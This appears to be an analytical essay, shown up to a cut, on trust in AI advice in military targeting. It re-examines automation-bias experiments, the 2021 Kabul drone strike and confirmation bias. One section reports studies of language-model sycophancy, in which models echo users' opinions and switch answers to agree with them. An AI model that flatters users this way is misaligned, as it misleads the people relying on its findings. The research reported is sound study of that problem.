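### The West Point cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment, run in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, most of whom will become army officers. It compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

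The cadets changed their answers in 14% of rounds with advice, compared with 23% for the public. The paper also gives rates of 6.5% and 11.6%, which must use a narrower count, but the ratio is similar. On that count, the cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was described as an AI or a human made almost no difference to them. The public responded little to either the testing status or the type of adviser.

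Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response was sensible given what the researchers had told the cadets, but the experiment can't show that their trust followed real accuracy, because the well-tested adviser and the other adviser were both right half the time.

### How many errors the cadets made

Kahn and colleagues' main result comes from the easier rounds, in which enough of the aircraft was visible to check the advice. They counted automation bias when a person switched to a wrong AI answer, and algorithm aversion when a person failed to switch to a right one. The public showed automation bias in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Algorithm aversion was far more common, at 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for the cadets.

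Those percentages appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. According to the paper, they cover only trials in which the AI contradicted that answer, but the totals don't fit that description. The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds, and about 45% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 1,580 trials, close to the published total of 1,592. The same calculation for the cadets gives 519, and the published total is 516. Because the AI was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of these trials, or roughly 800 for the public and 260 for the cadets.

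Automation bias here means following wrong advice, so it can occur only in trials where the advice is wrong. A regression in the same paper that includes only those trials gives rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. These are about double the published figures, as one would expect if the published figures cover all trials and half the advice was wrong.

The 45% aversion figure needs the same correction. If the public's 143 errors were 18.2% of the trials with wrong advice, there were about 786 such trials and about 806 with right advice. The 718 cases of "aversion" are therefore 89% of the trials with right advice. The same calculation gives 83% for the cadets.

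Most of the people counted as rejecting correct advice probably did not reject it. The count, which puts the rejection rate above four in five for both groups, seems to include everyone who kept their answer. Someone who had already answered correctly had no reason to switch when the AI agreed.

The practice scores allow a rough estimate of how often people rejected correct advice when their first answer was wrong. The public identified 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, and the cadets identified 77%. If both groups did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, the public started with a wrong answer in about 387 of the trials with correct advice and switched in about 88, rejecting the advice 77% of the time. The cadets started with a wrong answer in about 63 such trials and switched in about 46, rejecting the advice 27% of the time.

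| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| **Switched to a wrong AI answer** | 143 | 20 |
| Share of all trials (published) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice (regression) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Share of those that began with a right answer (rough estimate) | 35% | 11% |
| **Did not switch to a right AI answer** | 718 | 229 |
| Share of all trials (published) | 45.1% | 44.4% |
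| Share of trials with right advice (estimate) | 89% | 83% |
| Share of those that began with a wrong answer (rough estimate) | 77% | 27% to 68% |

The cadets' last figure is a range because it is sensitive to assumptions. If exactly half the advice they received was wrong, rather than the slightly smaller share that the regression implies, the rate rises from 27% to 51%. If the time limit and the hidden features also cut their accuracy from 77% to 65%, the rate reaches 68%. The public's rate stays close to 80% in both cases.

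On these estimates, both groups were still more likely to refuse a useful correction than to accept a harmful one. But the cadets probably refused fewer useful corrections than the public did. That undermines the paper's conclusion that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their aversion to AI advice.

The count may also not measure "algorithm aversion". The cadets changed their answers about as rarely for a human analyst as for an AI, which suggests that they trusted their own judgment over any adviser's. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer.

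### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, which at West Point includes work with AI, taught the cadets to use AI advice well, though they say they can't prove it. Skill could also explain the result, because the cadets were much better at identifying aircraft, and people who are good at a task have less reason to change their answers. The cadets' advantage remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but those scores are a crude measure of skill because they come from only five images.

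The cadets also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public, when AI tools had become far more common. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task doesn't depend on technical knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. The first point explains why the images were equally hard in both years, but it doesn't show that people were equally willing to accept an AI's advice, which is what the experiment measures.

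Other differences support the same conclusion. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the comparison group. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the others came from nine countries. Fewer than half the invited cadets took part, in return for a small course bonus. The cadets' automation bias rate is based on only 20 errors.

Knowledge of AI doesn't explain the gap either. In the regression, AI background had no detectable effect on following wrong advice. The cadets averaged 0.41 on the background index, close to the score of about 0.42 at which switching peaks in the earlier nine-country study's regression. The two studies weight the index differently, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they give no clear reason to expect cadets to switch less.

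The cadets' opinions of AI may have mattered more. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the public agreed by a margin of about 27 percentage points. People who doubt that AI is more accurate will follow fewer of its wrong answers, even if they are no better at spotting them.

### A task that leaves nothing to check

Colin Holbrook and colleagues found much stronger deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Their civilian participants briefly saw a series of images, each marked as an enemy or a civilian. They then had to recall how one of the images had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their identification, and their accuracy fell well below the roughly 70% they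 had achieved alone.

Part of the contrast with West Point comes from how cases were counted. Holbrook's rate covers only the cases in which the robot disagreed. Counted in a similar way, the public in the aircraft experiment gave up about 35% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, by the rough estimate above. That is still lower than Holbrook's rate, likely because Holbrook's images had disappeared by the time the robot spoke, so participants had only a fading memory to weigh against its confident advice. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could have checked the advice against features they had seen.

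The participants trusted the robot too much, since its advice was random, but they didn't know that. The result shows how readily people abandon a judgement about killing when they are unsure of it. It is weaker evidence of how they would treat a system with a known record.

### When an AI supplies the intelligence

Officers who approve strikes usually receive a report that already identifies a target and decide whether to attack, rather than identifying the target themselves and then hearing a second opinion. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested this decision in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes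 the method as an experimental survey in which participants assess intelligence from either an AI or human analysts.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from AI. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no automation bias. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the study's abstract, which calls the result "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion".

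Adding information about the sources led participants to treat the AI's intelligence much as they treated a human's. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, the second experiment showed participants three items of source data with each proposed strike.

This experiment has the most realistic participants and screen of the six, and it is good evidence that Israeli personnel don't automatically prefer a machine's advice. It is weaker evidence about whether they made errors, because a lower approval rate doesn't show that the rejected strikes were sound. An officer who hesitates to kill civilians on the recommendation of software with an unknown record may be trusting it the right amount.

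Officers who trust an AI less than human analysts may still rubber-stamp its proposals. Suppose officers approved 90% of the strikes proposed by human analysts and 80% of those proposed by an AI. If a third of the targets from each source were wrong, many officers would be over-trusting both.

The effect of the added detail is ambiguous for the same reason. It may have helped officers judge the intelligence, or it may have made the AI's output look more like a familiar human report. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to include targets that the source data showed to be wrong and see whether officers rejected more of them when given the added detail.

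The experiment also ties distrust of AI to restraint, because rejecting the advice means not firing. If the AI advised against a strike, officers who distrusted it would be more likely to attack. Kahn and colleagues cite a real case from 1988, when the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after dismissing what the researchers describe as a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

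Attitude surveys suggest that military caution about AI isn't limited to Israel. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Paul Lushenko with US officers. Lushenko used a conjoint design, which randomly varies several features of an imagined system to see which ones raise or lower trust. He found no sign that officers defer uncritically to machines. They trusted AI more when it was subject to international oversight, and rank made only a limited difference. But the officers were judging hypothetical systems, and an officer who favours strict oversight may still accept a wrong label from a real system when busy.

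### When people can see the target themselves

In the Australian experiment, trainee officers paid so little attention to AI labels that neither right nor wrong ones made a detectable difference. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy act as the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol. Each trainee watched 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger appeared, and could click the mouse to shoot. The rules allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had no labels, while others had boxes and labels like those of object-recognition software, which were sometimes wrong.

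The object the stranger carried mattered far more. In one series he had either a rifle or a camera. By the published estimates for the sharper footage, trainees made the right decision about 93% of the time when he carried a rifle but only about 29% of the time when he carried a camera, because they usually shot him.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants relied on their own eyes. They had also told participants that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. Both explanations are plausible. The camera clips make the result more troubling than a simple finding of no effect, because the trainees' own judgement was poor and correct labels that could have helped them did not. If the trainees noticed the labels and dismissed them, they showed algorithm aversion, with possibly fatal results. If they were watching the man's hands and never read the labels, the problem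 was attention or screen design.

The study was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. For the camera clips, correct labels could have raised or lowered the share of right decisions by up to about ten percentage points, given the margin of error. In the other series, with a gun or a phone, trainees were right about 95% of the time in the sharper footage, which left little room for the labels to improve their accuracy.

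### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Participants | Own answer before the advice? | Clear right answer? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 adults | Yes | Yes | Changed 23% of answers |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | Yes | Yes | Changed 14% of answers |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Civilians | Yes | Yes, but no longer visible | Gave way in most disagreements |
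| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | No | Partly a value judgement | Approved fewer strikes based on AI |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | No | Yes, under the rules of engagement | Labels made no detectable difference |
| Lushenko | US officers | No | No | Conditional trust |

High stakes are the usual explanation for algorithm aversion. Shereshevsky cites research in which people hesitate to rely on machines when a lot depends on the decision, and the Israeli results fit, since the gap grew with the expected collateral damage. But Holbrook's participants deferred to a robot even though they believed they were deciding about life and death in the simulation. High stakes may make people want to be careful, but they can only do so if they have something to check.

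The aircraft experiments probably underestimate how much a label influences an analyst using Maven. Participants had committed to an answer before they received any advice, and people tend to defend a position they have taken. A Maven analyst sees the software's yellow box at the same time as the image, and may never form an independent view. The experiments also could not measure omission errors, as Kahn and colleagues note, because participants could not revise their answers in the rounds without advice.

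The West Point and Israeli studies seem to conflict largely because they measure different things. The West Point study counts cadets' mistakes on a task with right answers, which shows whether their trust was misplaced. The Israeli study measures which sources people prefer when deciding how many civilian deaths are acceptable, and that decision has no right answer to check their trust against. Both findings could therefore be true of the same officer, who might prefer human intelligence and still miss most of an AI's errors.

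All these experiments were too short for participants to develop automation complacency, especially with an adviser that was wrong half the time. They used only ten aircraft rounds, 12 video clips or a few written scenarios. An officer who meets an unfamiliar system in a survey has good reason to be wary, but might check it much less after six months of correct detections. Because armed forces buy these systems for daily use, the lack of longer experiments is the most serious gap in the evidence for military aversion.

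The effect of time pressure is hard to isolate in these results. In the nine-country study, switching rose by about three percentage points in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined shorter viewing times with more hidden features. The time limit also applied to the first look at the aircraft, whereas a targeting officer is more often short of time afterwards, when deciding whether to check what the software has found.

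### Whether rubber-stamping is overstated

Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical scholars have repeated the claim that officers will rubber-stamp AI targets so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom, despite little evidence from military decisions. The four experiments with military participants give his argument reasonable support, because people did not routinely defer to AI in any of them. The cadets followed wrong advice less often than comparable civilians did, the Australians seemed to ignore the advice, and the Israelis and Americans trusted AI conditionally. Shereshevsky cautions that the Israeli study is only one study and has clear limitations.

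Critics reply that surveys don't reproduce the pace of a war. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many teams worked at once and planners may have prepared targets long before. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that human judgement may become procedural when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them.

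As the critics say, no experiment here included a queue of targets, a commander asking for more, or a long shift. But time pressure alone doesn't make people trust a machine. An officer with no time to check targets can approve or reject them all, depending largely on whether the organisation's rules let unchecked targets go forward. Approving them all looks like automation bias even when the officer distrusts the software, while rejecting them all looks like aversion to it.

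RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes the very brief reviews reported in the press to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue. Only automation bias requires trust in the machine, so these reports may be consistent with the wariness of the Israeli participants. When procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues hold the senior officers who wrote the procedures responsible for the resulting errors.

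The experiments give reason to doubt that soldiers naturally believe whatever an AI tells them, but they are much less reassuring about what happens to the targets. Shereshevsky himself sees a deeper risk in scale. He compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 in a day, or about 18,000 in a year. If officers distrusted the system enough to reject half of its targets, they would still approve about 9,000.

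## How confirmation bias joins analyst and machine in the same error

An officer can be wary of AI in general and still accept an output that fits what he already suspects. Confirmation bias, which also affects decisions made without machines, explains this where automation bias doesn't.

Confirmation bias can distort an analyst's work at three steps, each time through a choice that is easy to defend on a busy day. An analyst who suspects that a farmhouse is a weapons store may bias her search by requesting imagery only for the nights when lorries arrived. She may interpret a covered load as rifles when hay would look the same. And she may stop and write her report as soon as a second lorry appears, although she would have kept looking if the first week's pictures had shown only tractors.

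### Experiments with intelligence analysts

In *Human Factors of the Confirmation Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, Cook and Smallman (2008) gave 27 naval trainee analysts and reservists short cases with equal amounts of evidence for and against a hypothesis. The analysts selected more of the supporting evidence and ranked the most supportive items as the most important. Because the cases were balanced, this bias came from the analysts.

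In an experiment reported in *Expert Decisionmaking in Evolving Situations* (1989), Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner asked US Army intelligence analysts to judge where an enemy would attack, then gave them further reports. The analysts put more weight on reports that supported their first judgement and often dismissed contrary reports as enemy deception. That explanation can be reasonable, since enemies do deceive, but analysts could use it to explain away any contrary report.

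Neither experiment gave the analysts an AI tool, and in both the evidence arrived on paper, with nobody's life depending on it.

### The Kabul drone strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a California-based aid group. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and at least 170 Afghan civilians at the city's airport, and US forces expected another attack.

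Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people about the strike, including 22 who had taken part in it. His full report remains secret, but a one-page summary, the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the strike to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. It finds no violation of law and mentions no AI system. People drew the fatal conclusions themselves from drone video and intelligence reports, so the strike is an example of confirmation bias without an AI recommendation.

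The suspicion began with real intelligence. In the 36 hours before the strike, commanders received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, some of which conflicted, according to U.S. Central Command's (2021) briefing transcript. A white Corolla came up repeatedly. As many as six drones were watching a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, when Ahmadi's car stopped there at 8:52 a.m. White Corollas are among the most common cars in Kabul, but Said thought it was reasonable to be interested in one that stopped at that address.

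For the next eight hours, the people watching interpreted one ordinary act after another as preparation for an attack. The examples below come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's report on Said's briefing and from Azmat Khan's 2023 New York Times article, *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*, which is based on 66 pages of an earlier military investigation.

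| What the drones showed | How the military interpreted it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| A man handing over a computer bag | Suspicious, because the airport attack had involved one | Ahmadi collecting his employer's laptop |
| Men loading the boot with care | Explosives | A load that included canisters of water |
| An "erratic route" with many stops | An attempt to avoid surveillance | An aid worker driving colleagues around |
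| A man shutting a gate behind the car | An accomplice at a staging site | Ahmadi arriving home |
| A large fireball after the missile hit | Proof of explosives in the car | Probably a propane or gas tank |

The search was also lopsided, since General Kenneth McKenzie, who then led Central Command, told reporters that his forces had tracked nobody else as closely that day, partly because they had too few aircraft and partly because this seemed a good lead. This was a sensible use of scarce drones, but it meant that nobody knew how suspicious another white Corolla would have looked after eight hours of the same surveillance. Rockets hit the airport the next day. Times journalists identified the car that launched them as a white Toyota, about 200 metres from the compound where the surveillance had begun, so the tip may well have been right about a different car. Said thought the failure was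 in linking the intelligence to that particular house and vehicle.

Shortly before the strike, new intelligence indicated that the attack would come a day later, according to Khan, but the team fired because it worried about losing its target. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike that killed 10* reports that video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound. Nobody noticed in time. This oversight was not necessarily due to confirmation bias as well, since people miss small figures on a screen for many reasons, and the support crews could pass what they saw to the strike team only by text chat. Said concluded that better communication might have raised more doubts but still might not have prevented the strike, according to Army Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021). That seems right, since any doubts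 would have reached people who had spent a day interpreting what they saw as preparation for an attack.

Investigators can find bias in almost any decision once they know its outcome. If the car had carried a bomb, the same inferences would now be considered good detective work. The stronger evidence against the team is that the signs it relied on were weak even at the time, because a harmless driver would have produced most of them too.

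### Why eight hours of watching didn't help

McKenzie stressed that the strike was not rushed, because the team had followed the car for eight hours. A long watch helps only if observers weigh what they see correctly. The weight of a sign is the chance of seeing it if the person is an attacker, divided by the chance of seeing it if the person is harmless. People with confirmation bias tend to consider only the first of these chances. They may treat careful handling of a package as strong evidence of a bomb, even though someone carrying a laptop would handle it just as carefully.

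Suppose a car has one chance in 1,000 of belonging to the attackers, and observers see five unrelated signs. An attacker would show each sign 80% of the time and a harmless driver 60% of the time, so each sign multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.33. Together, the five signs multiply the odds by about 4.2, which raises the chance that the car is a threat to 0.4%. But suppose the observers wrongly believe that harmless drivers show each sign only 20% of the time. They would then multiply the odds by four for each sign, or by 1,024 for all five, and put the chance at about 51%. If they watched for a few more hours and saw five more signs, they would be almost certain.

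Said warned repeatedly against drawing lessons for the wider drone programme from what he called a "very unique" strike. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues instead that the case raises profound questions about the programme's basic methods. The deadline and the threat were unusual, but it is not unusual for observers to guess intentions from the way people drive and carry bags. A slower operation gives them more time to discover their mistake, but also more time to collect weak signs.

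### How a machine's output enters

An AI output can raise the first suspicion, as the tip about a white Corolla did in Kabul. If the software labels a lorry as a launcher, the analyst starts by looking for a launch tube, although without the label she might have assumed it was a lorry and looked for a load of timber.

An analyst may also form a suspicion before seeing the model's output, then take the output as corroboration. If a risk model gives a high score to an address the analyst already distrusts, the score can feel like a second, impartial judgment. Whether it is one depends on what information the model used, which the analyst often can't see.

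Finally, the analyst can skew the output through her choice of query. If she searches for every visit a suspect made to a mosque but never for his visits to shops, the resulting map shows a man who seems to go only to the mosque. The software has introduced no error of its own, but the map looks more objective than her hunch did.

### Counting one report twice

Apparent corroboration is most misleading when the analyst's suspicion and the model's score come from the same source. Let *T* mean that a house is a real threat, *H* that it is harmless, *R* that an informant has reported it, and *S* that the model has given it a high score. The correct calculation is:

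odds after both = odds before × P(*R* | *T*) / P(*R* | *H*) × P(*S* | *T*, *R*) / P(*S* | *H*, *R*)

P(*R* | *T*) is the probability of the report if the house is a threat. The last fraction measures how much the score adds for someone who already knows about the report.

Suppose one house in 100 in the district is a threat, and an informant is 20 times as likely to report a threat as a harmless house. The odds that a reported house is a threat are then 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. The analyst then consults a model that has only the same report as input on this house and gives it a high score. The model would score any reported house just as high, harmless or not, so the score adds no evidence and the probability stays at about 17%.

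An analyst who treats the score as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 20 again, to 400 to 99, so the probability seems to be 80%. Her arithmetic is correct, and the informant and the model may both be as good as their records suggest. But about 83 of every 100 houses with this evidence would be harmless.

In practice the overlap is often partial. If the model also used phone records that were three times as likely for a threat as for a harmless house, the correct figure would be about 38%. To calculate this, the analyst has to know which inputs the model used, but these are hard to trace when a system merges many feeds into one score. Her suspicion may also have entered the data earlier, such as through a note in a police database, so that the model's score reflects her own opinion. Feedback loops in policing data work this way over years.

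### Selective adherence in experiments

Selective adherence means following machine advice when it matches one's prior beliefs and discounting it when it does not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for it in the Netherlands (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). Participants judged teachers using a performance prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

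In the first study, with 605 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, so the study found no sign of automation bias. The second study, with 904 people, varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference.

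A third study, with 1,345 civil servants, did not reproduce the stereotype effect. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made the civil servants more wary. The Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. That is possible, but the scandal affected all the civil servants at once, so the study can't distinguish its influence from the simpler explanations that this result was due to chance or that officials differ from the public. One positive result and a failure to replicate it in the larger sample are weak support for selective adherence based on stereotypes.

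The evidence from police officers concerns expectations based on professional experience rather than stereotypes. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, had 124 Dutch officers respond to a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case a mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted escape routes and recommended one of two places to wait for the offenders. Interviews with other officers had established which place police would expect to be right. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, they would choose the one near the motorway, because such robbers usually flee in fast cars. The 124 participants completed 294 cases and rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7.

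| Recommendation | Trust without an explanation | Trust with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matched police experience | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Went against police experience | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust AI advice only if it confirms what they already thought, but "only" is too strong. Officers gave advice that didn't confirm their view an average rating of about 4.9, which is well above the midpoint of the scale and less than 0.4 points below the rating for advice that did.

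A gap of that size would also change few decisions on its own. In the study's model, each extra point of trust multiplied the odds that an officer followed the advice by about 1.28. If officers followed 70% of the advice that went against their experience, the higher trust would lead them to follow about 72% of the advice that matched it. Agreement could also affect the choice directly, without changing the trust rating. A comparison with officers who had no AI advice would have helped to show this, but Selten and colleagues left such a group out of their analysis because it didn't fit their hypotheses.

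Officers' general trust in technology may also explain the larger of the two gaps in the table. Among officers who received no explanation, those given matching advice reported up to 0.6 points more trust in technology generally than those given conflicting advice. Selten and colleagues consider this difference too small to matter and point out that the advice itself may have caused it, but it is about as large as the effect it might explain. The smaller gap, in the column with explanations, is safer evidence.

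Even if the effect is real, it isn't necessarily a bias. The cases had no correct answer, and an officer who knows that robbers take the motorway should trust a system more when it predicts they will.

*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of predictive policing with retired police officers and lay people, found that explanations had no statistically significant effect on trust, although those combining text and pictures raised the former officers' trust without improving their decisions. One of the explanations shows why they can be poor evidence. The system justified a place near the motorway by stating that robbers often flee that way, which officers had already told the researchers. An officer who took this as a further reason to go there would be counting police experience twice.

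### Language models that agree with the user

Unlike a map search, a language model can infer an analyst's opinion from the wording of her question and return it as a finding, which researchers call sycophancy. One cause is training on human ratings. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) showed that raters sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

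Fanous and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *SycEval* by asking three widely used models questions about mathematics and medicine and then contradicting their answers. The models switched to the user's side in 58% of cases. They went from a wrong answer to a right one in 44% of cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in 15%. Switching often helped, but only because the user happened to be right. All three models are now well out of date, and current ones may have quite different rates.

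*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with an agreeable model became more convinced that they were in the right. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more, so users may be unlikely to notice the problem and complain.

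The closest experiment to an analyst's work is *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), by Batista and Griffiths. They asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule behind sets of numbers with an AI's help. An ordinary chatbot tended to offer examples that fitted the rule the person already had in mind. These examples did not have to be false to make people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. About five times as many people found the rule when the examples were drawn at random from all the sets that fitted it.

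None of these experiments involved intelligence analysts, and agencies keep most measurements of their own systems secret. The danger is still clear, because Maven users can already question their data through a language model. Suppose that a model, asked neutrally whether a vehicle is a launcher, answers yes for 80% of launchers and 20% of lorries. A yes then multiplies the odds that the vehicle is a launcher by four. If the analyst adds that she thinks it is a launcher, the model might answer yes for 95% of launchers and 70% of lorries. A yes would then multiply the odds by less than 1.4, so her remark would have removed most of its value. A no would become slightly more informative because the model would give it so rarely, but an analyst who already believes the vehicle is a launcher is the person least likely to take a no seriously.

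### Why the same bias leads to acceptance and rejection

Two analysts can look at the same detection and reach different conclusions without either being biased. Suppose the software labels 90% of launchers and 10% of lorries as launchers. The label then multiplies the odds that the object is a launcher by nine. An analyst who already had good reason to put the chance of a launcher at 50% should now put it at 90%. A colleague with good reason to start from 5% should put it at about 32%, and might sensibly hold back.

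Bias begins when an analyst's earlier belief changes how much weight she gives the label. If the doubtful colleague decides only after seeing an unwelcome label that the software is unreliable near trees, and so lets the label multiply the odds by two, her estimate ends up under 10%. She may be right about the trees, but if she would never have raised the objection against a label she liked, she is applying a stricter standard to unwelcome evidence. An observer would record her decision as algorithm aversion and her colleague's ready acceptance of a welcome label as automation bias, though both could come from the same habit. The crew of the Vincennes, who dismissed a correct identification of an airliner, may have done so for this reason.

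In its extreme form, selective adherence cancels the benefit of the software. Suppose again that an analyst is right about 70 vehicles in 100 and the software about 90, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If she accepts the software's answer only when it matches her own, she still gets 70 right, as she would without it. But she becomes more confident, because its answers match hers for 66 vehicles, even though both are wrong about three of those.

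The problem is worse if the software has learned from analysts like her, as may happen when developers train it on the detections those analysts accepted and rejected. Suppose that all ten of its errors are also among her 30. The two now agree on 80 vehicles and are wrong about ten of them, so their agreed answers are nearly three times as likely to be wrong as before. They disagree on the other 20, and the software is right every time. She rejects all 20 corrections and lets through all ten shared errors. Selten and colleagues reach the same conclusion about police officers, who may overrule a faulty system when it contradicts their experience but won't correct it when its output matches their prejudices. They may also resist a fairer system because its output doesn't match those prejudices.

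## How optimism bias shapes decisions to deploy and rely on AI

Optimism bias leads officials to overestimate how well an AI system will work when they decide whether to buy it, where to use it and how many people will check its output. Officials make these decisions before analysts see any alerts from the system, and each decision involves a forecast of its performance.

Optimism bias is easy to confuse with overconfidence in one's own judgement. An analyst who feels 90% sure of her labels but gets only 70% of them right is overconfident, even if she thinks the software is hopeless. The planning fallacy is a narrower error, in which people underestimate the time or money a task will take despite knowing that similar tasks overran. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) found that students who expected to finish a thesis in about 34 days took about 56. A salesman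 who advertises a scanner as accurate when he knows it raises false alarms is responding to an incentive to oversell. He isn't showing bias, because he doesn't believe his own forecast.

### The psychological evidence and its critics

Weinstein's *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980) is the founding study of optimism bias. In it, 258 college students compared their own chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them than to their classmates, and bad events less likely. Any one student may well have been right, but a group's chances can't be better than average on average, so the students as a group were too optimistic.

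Many later studies used a scale from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely) and treated an average below zero for a bad event as optimism. Harris and Hahn argued in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (2011) that unbiased people could produce the same result. In *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (2017), Harris, de Molière and colleagues used lung cancer, which affects about 6% of people in Britain, to illustrate the problem.

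Imagine that everyone knows their own future. The 6% who will get the disease circle +3. The other 94% have no risk, which is a little below the average of 6%, so they circle −1. The average answer is:

0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

A researcher would call this optimism, although nobody has made a mistake. The average would be zero only if the unlucky 6% chose a number nearly 16 times as far from zero as everyone else's, but the scale stops at 3. Small samples add to the apparent optimism because they tend to include too few of the unlucky minority. People also tend to overestimate how common a rare disease is, since random errors in a very low estimate mostly push it up, so their own risk looks low by comparison.

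Rare good events help to distinguish optimism from the statistical effect. Optimists should expect more than their share of them, whereas the statistical effect makes people look pessimistic because most correctly expect not to experience them. Kruger (2004), in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, found pessimism about rare good events and also about common bad ones. Harris and colleagues then ran five studies that controlled for the statistical problems and found no remaining optimism.

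Other researchers ask people to estimate a risk, tell them the true rate and ask again, which avoids the comparison with an average person. If people revise their estimates more after good news than after bad, their beliefs will become more optimistic over time. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias*, found this pattern when people judged their own risks. Critics argued that it was another artefact, but *Optimistic update bias holds firm* still found it in three tests based on their objections. *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* later failed to reproduce a result that had supported the critics.

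The updating experiments are therefore better evidence for optimism bias than the comparison studies, though the dispute isn't over. Their findings may not apply fully to an official reading a test report. Garrett and Sharot also found lopsided updating when people judged risks to the population, but could explain it by people's prior beliefs. An official who treats an error rate as a fact about some software may therefore update fairly, but if she has staked her career on the programme, she may discount bad results as people do bad news about their own risks.

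Few experiments have directly tested optimism bias among security decision-makers. In *Mitigating Human Errors and Cognitive Bias for Human-AI Synergy in Cybersecurity*, Cau and Spano describe it as the belief that "I/we won't be a target", or too much faith in security measures, and call for experiments designed to produce particular biases. In one study they review, Jalali and colleagues found that experienced managers did no better than novices in a game about investing in cyber defences before an attack. But the game tested how people cope with delay and uncertainty, so it can't show whether the players were too optimistic.

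For AI surveillance and targeting, the available evidence is mostly a set of expectations that later measurements contradicted.

### Reading test accuracy as field accuracy

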